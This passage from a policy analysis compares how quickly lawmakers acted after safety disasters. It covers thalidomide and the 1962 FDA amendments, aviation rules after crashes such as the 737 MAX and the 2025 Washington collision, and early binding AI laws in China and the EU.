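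### Thalidomide in the United States

Many women took thalidomide, a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal, for morning sickness. In September 1960, the drug's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA less than a month earlier.

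Kelsey thought the evidence was poor. Much of it was anecdotes and testimonials from doctors the company employed, and nobody had checked whether the rats in the safety tests had absorbed the drug. She declared the application incomplete, which kept it from taking effect after 60 days. She kept blocking it for 19 months while company officials complained that she was a nitpicker, according to her obituary in the Portland Press Herald.

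She did not know at first that thalidomide could damage a developing foetus. Doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the damage in children born there, and the company then withdrew its application. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

Hooper and Henderson (2024), two critics of the FDA, give a less flattering account in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. They repeat a claim that Kelsey had lost part of the file and kept asking for information to hide the fact. The claim came from a man who said he had worked with her at a drug company after her career at the FDA, but she stayed at the agency until she was 90, which is a good reason to doubt him. Hooper and Henderson are more convincing when they say that luck played a large part, because harm to patients abroad revealed the danger while American officials were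 still asking questions.

Thalidomide was not on the American market, but about 20,000 patients took it as an experimental drug, 624 of them reportedly while pregnant. The 1938 act exempted drugs that qualified experts were testing, and the FDA hardly supervised the tests. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. The usual American total of 17 also includes babies whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

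On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about the "heroine" of the FDA who had kept a bad drug off the market. Kefauver encouraged the press to pursue the story. Within weeks, Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. Congress passed a revised version unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story appeared.

### Why the law was about effectiveness

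Hooper and Henderson regard the 1962 law as a non sequitur because thalidomide worked as a sedative and against nausea. Its problem was safety, and the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. They are largely right about how the effectiveness requirement got into the law. It was in Kefauver's bill before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, and his bill was the one available when people wanted Congress to act.

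But safety and effectiveness are hard to separate. Almost every useful drug harms somebody, so a regulator has to know how a drug helps patients to decide whether its risks are acceptable. George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner, testified in 1964 that applying a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market. Before 1962 his agency did consider whether life-saving drugs worked, but it could not require companies to provide evidence that they did. An FDA lawyer later told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Doctors now use thalidomide and related drugs to treat multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with warnings for pregnant women.

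Other parts of the 1962 law dealt directly with what had gone wrong with thalidomide, which the FDA had in mind when it drafted provisions for the revised bill. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to give the FDA its animal test results and a plan for the human trials, and the rules required the subjects' consent. Congress also ended automatic approval, so a reviewer no longer had to find fault with an application every 60 days to keep a doubtful drug off the market.

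These changes weaken Hooper and Henderson's claim that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy. Tighter control of trials could have protected some of the ten American babies harmed by the experimental tablets. The critics have a better case about the final review, because a company could have met the new animal-testing requirements in good faith and still missed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

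The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, which excluded the testimonials that had filled thalidomide's application. The law made new drugs more expensive to develop, although it had grown out of Kefauver's inquiry into high drug prices. *Orphans in the Market* reports that Congress dropped his patent restrictions and most of the other provisions meant to increase price competition. Congress kept a requirement to show a drug's generic name in advertisements.

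### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

The effectiveness requirement also covered medicines that the FDA had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. The agency did not have enough staff to re-examine them, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up panels of outside experts. The FDA took much longer to act on the panels' findings than Congress had taken to pass the law. By 1984 it had ruled on most of about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Some cases remained open for decades afterwards.

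Manufacturers fought the review in court. Upjohn defended Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, by citing its wide use, but a federal appeals court held in 1970 that commercial success was not substantial evidence. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*. The agency could set detailed requirements for a well-controlled study, as it had in 1970, and could deny a hearing to a company that had no such study. Hynson had offered enough evidence to get a hearing, but under the rule the FDA did not have to hold one for every ineffective product.

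The FDA had an easier task in court than NHTSA did in the same years. Congress had made the manufacturer responsible for providing the evidence, so the FDA won if it was missing.

### Peltzman and the missing drugs

The 1962 law greatly increased the work of bringing a drug to market. Seidman quotes figures from the manufacturer Parke-Davis, whose 1938 application for an epinephrine product was 27 pages long. Another drug needed 430 pages in 1958. The company's contraceptive Norlestrin needed 12,370 pages in 1962, and its anaesthetic ketamine about 72,000 in 1968. The drugs were very different, but that can hardly explain the whole increase.

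In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the most influential estimate of what patients had lost. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. He assumed that companies developed more of them when demand for medicines grew, and estimated that relationship from data for 1948 to 1962, including prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used it to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 under the old law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the result as a fall from 41 a year to 16, about 60 per cent. Peltzman attributed the entire difference to the amendments.

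Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman tested for this in two ways. First, he looked at ratings by expert panels, which had judged fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. Second, he compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing bad drugs, demand should have fallen as the doctors gained experience, but he found little difference.

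Peltzman calculated from these comparisons that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. He estimated that it also cost them $300 million to $400 million a year through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss by his estimate was $250 million to $350 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions. He also thought getting important drugs sooner would be worth the risk of more disasters like thalidomide, but that part of his analysis was much more speculative.

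The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before the amendments, and that the number of really important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model already allowed for the earlier decline, and most academic lists of important drugs showed a fall. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. This was partly unfair, because nobody can name a drug that a company never developed. He mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs on sale in Britain. Practolol turned out to be a bad example, because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

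A more serious problem was that Peltzman's method counted every change after 1962 as an effect of the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes. Researchers might have already found the easier drugs. Better science had made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have done the tests even without the law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that fewer risky drugs would have entered testing even if the FDA had done nothing.

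Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the 1962 amendments from these causes. British companies had access to the same science and had seen far more of the harm from thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of about six in the United States and three in Britain. The researchers assumed that none of the British decline was due to regulation, and estimated that the amendments had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was over a third of the total increase.

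This comparison is more persuasive than Peltzman's forecast, although it has only two years of British data from before 1962. It probably understates the effect of the American law, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. The comparison suggests that Peltzman was right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. Neither study could put a reliable value on the disasters that stricter testing prevented.

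Some of the delay came from how the FDA used its powers. Between 1968 and 1972 it approved no new heart drugs, and agency staff told Seidman that one very distrustful official had been able to block them. Managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970. By 1974 William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had documented how far the United States lagged behind Britain, was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. The head of the agency's drug bureau had by then retracted the claim that Americans were missing nothing.

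### Paying for faster reviews

The complaints about delay continued. According to rough figures that Grabowski and colleagues used, the average review of a successful new drug had lengthened from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In 1990 the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* still complained of reviews lasting two to three years, and asked how many people had died waiting for each life-saving drug the FDA announced.

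Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their drugs, and the FDA agreed to decide on standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six. In 1997 Congress cut the standard period to ten months. If the FDA missed a deadline, the drug was not automatically approved, as it would have been under the 1938 act, but the agency faced criticism from investors and patient groups.

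Approval times fell, and one evaluation that Mulligan cites found large gains for consumers with little loss of safety. But Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that Carpenter, the doctor Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan James Zucker found signs of a problem when they examined new drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were three times as likely as others to leave the market later, and two to seven times as likely to receive the FDA's most severe safety warning.

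The researchers looked for signs that these drugs had been riskier from the start and found none, so rushed decisions are a plausible explanation. But they compared drugs that the FDA approved at different points in the review, which cannot show whether faster reviews did more harm than good overall. Patients may have benefited from earlier access to most drugs even if reviewers made more mistakes near the deadline.

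Deadlines had much less effect without funding. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on generic drugs but set no penalty for being late, and the agency rarely met the deadline. Even after Congress added fees for generic drugs in 2012, the median time to approval rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015.

### The two laws compared

| | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bill or hearings began | June 1933 | 1959 |
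| Disaster became major US news | October 1937 | July 1962 |
| President signed | 25 June 1938 | 10 October 1962 |
| From news to signature | About 8½ months | Under 3 months |
| Known US victims | 105 deaths | About 17 births |
| Main changes after the disaster | Safety review before sale | Control of human trials, end of automatic approval, stronger proof of effectiveness |
| Main losses for supporters | FDA control of advertising | Shorter patents and most price measures |

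The 1962 figure depends on treating the *Washington Post* story as the trigger. Counting instead from November 1961, when German doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects, gives about 11 months.

In both cases Congress already had a bill when the disaster happened, and the disaster changed the bill's content as well as its chances of passing. Supporters gained most on the points that the disaster illustrated. The elixir deaths did not strengthen the case for FDA control of advertising, and supporters lost on that point in March 1938, five months after the deaths. Thalidomide had no bearing on patents, and Kefauver did not get the patent provisions back into his bill.

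The second law passed faster, although far fewer Americans had been harmed. The industry probably had less reason to fight once the patent provisions were gone. Newspapers could also present Kelsey as a heroine, and her work showed that one determined reviewer could make a difference, whereas the inspectors of 1937 had arrived after the deaths. Roosevelt never made Copeland's bill a priority, but Kennedy was pressing for a stronger law within weeks of the story.

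## Air safety rules after major crashes

A plane crash kills many people at once and nearly always makes the news, so aviation is a good test of how fast a government can act while the public is watching. The industry was also more willing to be regulated than carmakers, who were still trying to avoid mandatory federal standards in the mid-1960s. Aircraft makers and operators asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because few people would pay to fly while flying seemed dangerous, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

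### The Federal Aviation Act of 1958

On 30 June 1956, two airliners left Los Angeles about three minutes apart on courses that crossed. They collided over the Grand Canyon at 21,000 feet, killing all 128 people on board. Both were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots alone were responsible for avoiding other aircraft, according to CBS News. The Civil Aeronautics Board found that the pilots had not seen each other.

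Better air traffic control would almost certainly have prevented the collision, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes how Congress reversed a series of budget cuts and paid to modernise the system. The existing regulators also used their own powers to extend control to most airspace at or above 24,000 feet, though the collision had happened 3,000 feet below that level.

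Congress did not create a new agency at this point, partly because an inquiry was already under way. In February 1956, four months before the collision, President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to plan the country's aviation facilities. Curtis issued an interim report in April 1957 so that Congress could act that year, but it recommended only a temporary Airways Modernization Board. In May he proposed a permanent independent agency. In August Congress passed a law in which it set up the board and asked for a plan, due by 15 January 1959, to create such an agency.

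Money could pay for radar and controllers, but it could not resolve the split between civil and military authorities, which managed their flights separately. A single agency would take some control from the armed forces. On 21 April 1958 a fighter hit a United Airlines flight near Las Vegas, and on 20 May a military training jet hit a Capital Airlines flight over Maryland. The two collisions killed 61 people, fewer than half as many as the Grand Canyon collision, but they showed more clearly why one authority should control all flights. *Air Law*, a law review article on the 1958 act, draws the same lesson from them.

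Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma introduced a bill the day after the Maryland collision, according to the Enterprise Services Center's *MMAC Celebrates 75 Years*. On 13 June Eisenhower told Congress that he had planned to send his recommendations early in its next session, but that the collision had made the need "so urgent" that Congress should act at once. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958.

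The act therefore took 95 days counting from the Maryland collision, or nearly 26 months counting from the earlier one. The shorter time mostly reflects the Maryland collision speeding up, perhaps by less than a year, a reform that the president and Congress already intended to make. The FAA's *A Historical Perspective* also gives the approach of jet airliners as a reason for the act.

The new Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took over air traffic control and safety rules. The act also let the agency's head issue immediate orders in a safety emergency, without notice or a hearing.

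### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

The FAA issues three main certificates for airliners: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturing process, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. Certification is a form of premarket approval, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces the use of private inspectors to the 1920s.

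In 2005 the FAA gave its system of delegating safety checks to companies its current form, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A unit inside the company examines and tests products on the FAA's behalf. Its members are on the company's payroll but are supposed to act independently. The FAA said that delegating routine work freed its own engineers for new or critical problems. The agency would also have struggled to do all the work itself. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff for some 1,600 manufacturers, and the office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40.

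Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. If a change is not too extensive, the FAA can amend an old type certificate instead of issuing a new one, and it had done this for every earlier version of the 737. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected the nose's tendency to rise. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically.

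MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the direction of the airflow. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots brought it back up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again.

Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, after test flights had begun, and that September the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer to Boeing. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in early 2017. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, which Elias summarises, found that the FAA did not receive a full account of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after one MAX had already crashed.

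The audit also described Boeing's 2016 survey of its ODA unit members, in which almost 40 per cent reported feeling undue pressure. This suggests that the independence on which the system depended was weak, although a survey of perceptions cannot show that pressure changed any particular decision.

### Two crashes and a grounding

The first of the two MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610, killed all 189 people on board off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, the kind of order it uses to require repairs, inspections or new procedures for aircraft already in service. The FAA used this one to tell American operators how their pilots should respond to repeated nose-down commands, and extended it to the worldwide fleet in December.

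In late November the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not changed. It decided that the new procedure would control the risk until July 2019 while Boeing rewrote MCAS. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

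China, the European Union and others quickly grounded the MAX, but on 11 March the FAA told foreign regulators only that it expected to require design changes by April. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, saying it had waited for evidence linking the two crashes. The FAA's decision in November to keep the MAX flying seems more serious than the three-day wait that critics concentrated on, because the agency already had its own estimate of the danger and was relying on pilots to manage a fault they had only just heard of.

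The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, using a power Congress had given it decades earlier. The order stayed in force until November 2020, when the FAA approved software changes, a sensor warning light and new pilot training. Some people have proposed similar emergency powers over AI models.

A grounding also makes delay harmful to the manufacturer, so Boeing had a strong reason to finish repairing the MAX. Airlines could not fly it until the FAA was satisfied, whereas carmakers could keep selling cars without airbags while NHTSA reconsidered its rule. But a regulator needs good evidence of danger to justify such an expensive order, and the FAA did not ground the MAX until two had crashed.

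### The certification law of 2020

The MAX returned to passenger service in Brazil on 9 December 2020. President Donald Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 27 December, 21½ months after the second crash. The FAA had already approved the aircraft's repairs without the law, which was mainly meant to change how the agency checked later designs.

In early October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress had passed a law directing the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of its power to delegate. The 2020 act repealed two of those provisions.

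Investigators disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. An expert committee appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was appropriate and effective, though it wanted ODA units to be more independent. It also thought that requiring an entirely new type certificate would not have made the aircraft safer. The majority staff of the House transportation committee were much harsher in September 2020, describing conflicts of interest, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and a "grossly insufficient" review by the FAA.

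In February 2021 the inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that its weaknesses had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. This is probably the best argument for the new law, because stricter enforcement of the old process might not have caught the problem. But the weak process doesn't fully explain the misunderstanding. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and almost any approval system can fail if the regulator receives false information.

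The act kept delegation but added more controls. It banned anyone from interfering with ODA members, for example by putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work. It also provided for an independent review of Boeing's ODA and new protection for whistleblowers, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The FAA had to review its assumptions about how pilots respond to alarms, and newly certified airliners had to have modern alerting systems that help pilots deal with several warnings.

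Manufacturers also had to adopt a safety management system, a formal company-wide procedure for finding and reducing risks. The FAA had started work on such a rule in 2014 but had not published a proposal by September 2021. It issued the final rule in April 2024, about ten years after starting work. The order from Congress probably helped, but the rule still took 40 months after the act.

### The reforms in 2026

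Congress relaxed the act's requirement for new alerting systems before it could affect the MAX. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not yet certified, and the new systems would have made their cockpits different from those of the MAX aircraft already flying. Boeing and its customers wanted the cockpits to match. In December 2022 Congress exempted any aircraft whose maker had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, it required two smaller safety improvements on every MAX, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025).

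The exemption could be defended on safety grounds, since pilots who move between versions may make fewer mistakes if the controls are the same. But it also meant that the requirement did not apply to new versions of the aircraft that had prompted it.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft approved under the full requirements of the 2020 act, which include stricter safety assessments and studies of how pilots use the aircraft. The exemption for alerting systems qualifies that description.

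The MAX 10's approval also started the timetable for the two improvements, one that deals with false readings from the angle-of-attack sensors and one that lets pilots silence certain warnings. Newly certificated 737s must have both from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. The last aircraft may therefore receive them eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The FAA required the essential repairs to MCAS, the system with the original fault, much earlier.

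Boeing has regained some of the authority it lost. The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks, and their findings were similar. In July 2026, the FAA said Boeing could issue the certificates for both models itself (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

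These certificates cover the condition of each finished aircraft, so the decision does not directly affect the kind of design review that missed the danger of MCAS. The trial is reasonable evidence that Boeing's inspectors can do the job, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing it to the same standard, because they knew during the trial that the FAA was comparing results.

The new law did not prevent poor manufacturing either. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA again used its existing powers, this time to limit MAX production to 38 planes a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

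### Colgan Air and the 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. In August 2010, about 18 months later, Congress passed a law on pilots' experience, training and rest.

The victims' families played a large part in getting the law passed. They attended hearings, met members of Congress and kept returning to Washington after most reporters had moved on. Opponents found it hard to dismiss them as an interest group because they had nothing to gain financially from stricter rules for pilots. The families kept organising after the law passed and have opposed attempts to weaken it.

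The law led to new limits on passenger pilots' working hours, which vary with the time of day, the number of flights and the time zones crossed. The FAA also raised the minimum rest between duty periods from eight hours to ten. Cargo pilots remained under more flexible rules.

The more controversial part of the law concerned first officers, the second pilots on a flight, who could previously fly for an airline with about 250 hours of experience. Congress required them to qualify for the same kind of certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours. It let the FAA accept fewer hours from pilots with suitable academic training, and former military pilots and graduates of approved college courses can now qualify with less than the full 1,500.

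The FAA issued its rule in 2013. Congress had set the certificate requirement to take effect that August even if the agency had not finished. Airlines therefore had much less to gain from delay than carmakers do when NHTSA is late, because without the FAA's rule they would probably have faced a requirement with fewer exceptions.

Critics point out that both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have disqualified either of them. Regional airlines add that it has made pilots harder to recruit, and argue that good classroom and simulator training can be worth more than hundreds of hours flying small aircraft. Supporters, including safety advocates and some members of Congress, consider the rule vital.

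The accident record cannot show whether the flight-hours requirement made flying safer. The United States had no other airline crash on a similar scale until January 2025, but airlines also adopted the new rest rules and formal safety management systems in those years. The critics seem right that the pilots' number of flight hours had little to do with the crash near Buffalo. Experience may still matter, but Congress chose a requirement that was easy to write down and count.

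Agencies can evidently be slow to carry out orders to loosen rules, too. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to approve training programmes that would let more people become first officers with fewer than 1,500 flight hours, while keeping the main requirement. In February 2026 FAA officials said they had drawn up the standards internally but had no date for issuing them, HSToday reported. GAO recommended that the agency publish a timetable.

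### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport within days, and made further changes after investigators found that close calls there had been frequent.

Congress focused on ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows its pilots the aircraft nearby. Aircraft around busy airports already had to have ADS-B Out, but not ADS-B In. The armed forces could switch off ADS-B Out on sensitive missions, but the Black Hawk was flying without it on a training flight. Investigators also found that the helicopter's equipment would not have worked even if the crew had switched it on.

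The Senate unanimously passed its bill, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. In April 2026 the House passed a broader bill, the ALERT Act, which tried to address all 50 recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Both chambers agreed that something should be done, but they spent months negotiating the details. In July the NTSB pressed them to reconcile the two bills (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Negotiators settled the terms for civil aircraft in November and the terms for military aircraft on 7 December, more than 22 months after the collision.

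*Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes an agreement that would require aircraft that already need ADS-B Out to carry and use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. The military could no longer use its exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights or transporting other federal officials. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country, and a new office would coordinate the agency's work with the Department of Defense.

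The bill had not become law when its sponsors announced the deal. They expected to add it to a year-end package, probably one to fund the government, according to JC Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026). *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, says the bill "immediately closes" the military loophole, but the FAA would have a year to change its regulations and agreements to match.

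Victims' families again lobbied hard, and many made several trips to the Capitol. They helped keep the bill alive but could not quickly resolve the dispute over military flights. That dispute resembled one in the 1950s, when civil and military aircraft also shared the sky under different authorities. Congress settled the earlier dispute in 1958, within about three months of the Maryland collision, when President Eisenhower, a former general, was asking for the change.

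### Orders, laws and equipment

The table counts from each accident. For the MAX, it starts with the second crash.

| Accident | First major FAA order | Statute | Last main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, June 1956 | FAA did not yet exist | Nearly 26 months | None comparable |
| Colgan Air, February 2009 | No grounding | About 18 months | About 4½ years (pilot experience) |
| Ethiopian Airlines, March 2019 | 3 days (grounding) | 21½ months | Over 10½ years (aircraft improvements) |
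| Washington, January 2025 | Days (helicopter limits) | Not passed after 22 months | Nearly 7 years, if the bill passes (ADS-B In) |

The FAA can act within days when it already has the legal power and the danger comes from a particular aircraft or route. Congress took well over a year to pass each statute in the table. Equipment deadlines are the furthest off because airlines may have to refit thousands of aircraft.

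Congress often enacts air safety measures as part of bills that it is under heavy pressure to pass. The 2010 pilot law also extended the FAA's programmes. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes the 2020 reform as one division of a huge spending bill that included pandemic relief. Attaching a measure to such a bill can spare it months of waiting for a vote. Industry can use the same method, and Boeing's exemption from the alerting requirement also passed in a spending bill.

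### The independent investigator

Aviation also has an official accident investigator that is separate from its regulator. Before 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote safety rules and investigated accidents, so it could end up judging its own rules. The 1958 act gave the job of writing safety rules to the FAA and left investigations with the board. The NTSB took over investigations in 1967 and became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975.

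The NTSB works out the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them. Because it did not approve the aircraft or design the routes, it has less reason than the FAA to play down official mistakes. After the Washington collision, it found that the FAA had missed years of warning signs. The FAA might have reached the same conclusion if it had investigated itself, but fewer people would have trusted it to.

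Investigators also give legislators proposals while interest in the problem is still high. In September 2019, after taking part in the MAX investigations, the NTSB urged the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots would react to several alarms at once. The 2020 act addressed the same issue. Both bills on the Washington collision drew on NTSB recommendations. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

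The NTSB can also investigate road crashes and criticise NHTSA. According to *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023), the NTSB published a letter in February 2021 attacking NHTSA's hands-off approach to automated driving. That June, NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving such systems but did not set a safety standard for them. The letter may have contributed to the order, though NHTSA was also investigating a violent Tesla crash at the time.

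Fodouop mentions that aviation specialists have called the FAA a "tombstone agency", meaning that it acts only after people die. The nickname is unfair to the FAA's routine certification and inspections, which prevent accidents, but it fits the history of ADS-B In better. The NTSB had repeatedly recommended requiring ADS-B In, and some airlines and many private pilots already used it, but it was still not required when the two aircraft collided in 2025. Unlike the FAA, however, the NTSB does not have to find the money to equip a whole fleet or weigh that cost against other safety measures.

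## Binding AI laws adopted from 2023 to 2026

Congress passed its main drug, car and air safety laws after people had died, but the AI laws that China, the European Union, California and New York adopted between 2023 and 2025 did not follow a comparable disaster. If these laws had a common trigger, it was OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It showed the public how fast the technology was improving, but legislators could not point to victims or to a particular failure that the laws should prevent.

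### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It adopted the final text on 23 May, issued it on 10 July and set it to take effect on 15 August (CAC, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The CAC and six other agencies published the text on 13 July (Cooley, *China Issues Measures On Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), giving companies 33 days to prepare.

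China's generative AI measures apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully, mark artificial images and video, protect personal information and handle complaints. They must also give clear rules to the people who label training data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

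Illegal output under the Chinese measures includes political speech. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to subvert the state. The measures therefore partly extend China's censorship, and they hardly deal with the dangers that American legislators later had in mind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

The CAC softened several duties between April and July. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy. The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, replaced the draft's fines with penalties in existing laws, and exempted companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

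China could move quickly because it did not need a new statute. Digital Policy Alert's English translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists the older laws the agencies relied on, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The CAC had also issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media shortly afterwards, so it already had an algorithm register and labelling requirements to build on. The first American car standards were quick for a similar reason, but NHTSA had to expect lawsuits from carmakers, whereas Chinese companies have little chance of overturning such a rule in court. The fair comparison is with American rulemaking under an existing law, and even by that measure four months from draft to compliance is very fast.

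### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, for example those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. For chatbots, the main requirement was to tell people they were dealing with a machine. This scheme suited single-purpose software, but people could use ChatGPT for almost anything.

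The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve an EU law. They had not begun negotiating a joint text when ChatGPT came out. Parliament then added duties for the companies that develop the underlying models. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that these companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European start-ups. That December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties for providers of models that could pose "systemic risk".

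ChatGPT probably affected what the EU AI Act covered more than how quickly it passed, much as the elixir sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to add a new section to the 1938 drug bill. The act took about 38 months from proposal to adoption in June 2024, and the duties on models gave negotiators another issue to resolve.

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) originally set four dates on which its duties would apply:

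- February 2025 for the banned practices
- August 2025 for general-purpose models
- August 2026 for most other rules, including those on high-risk uses such as hiring
- August 2027 for high-risk AI in products that already had their own safety laws

### Postponing the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, which were due to apply in less than nine months, on 2 August 2026. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 and wanted to adopt it before that date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The European Parliament (2026) voted for the agreed text on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

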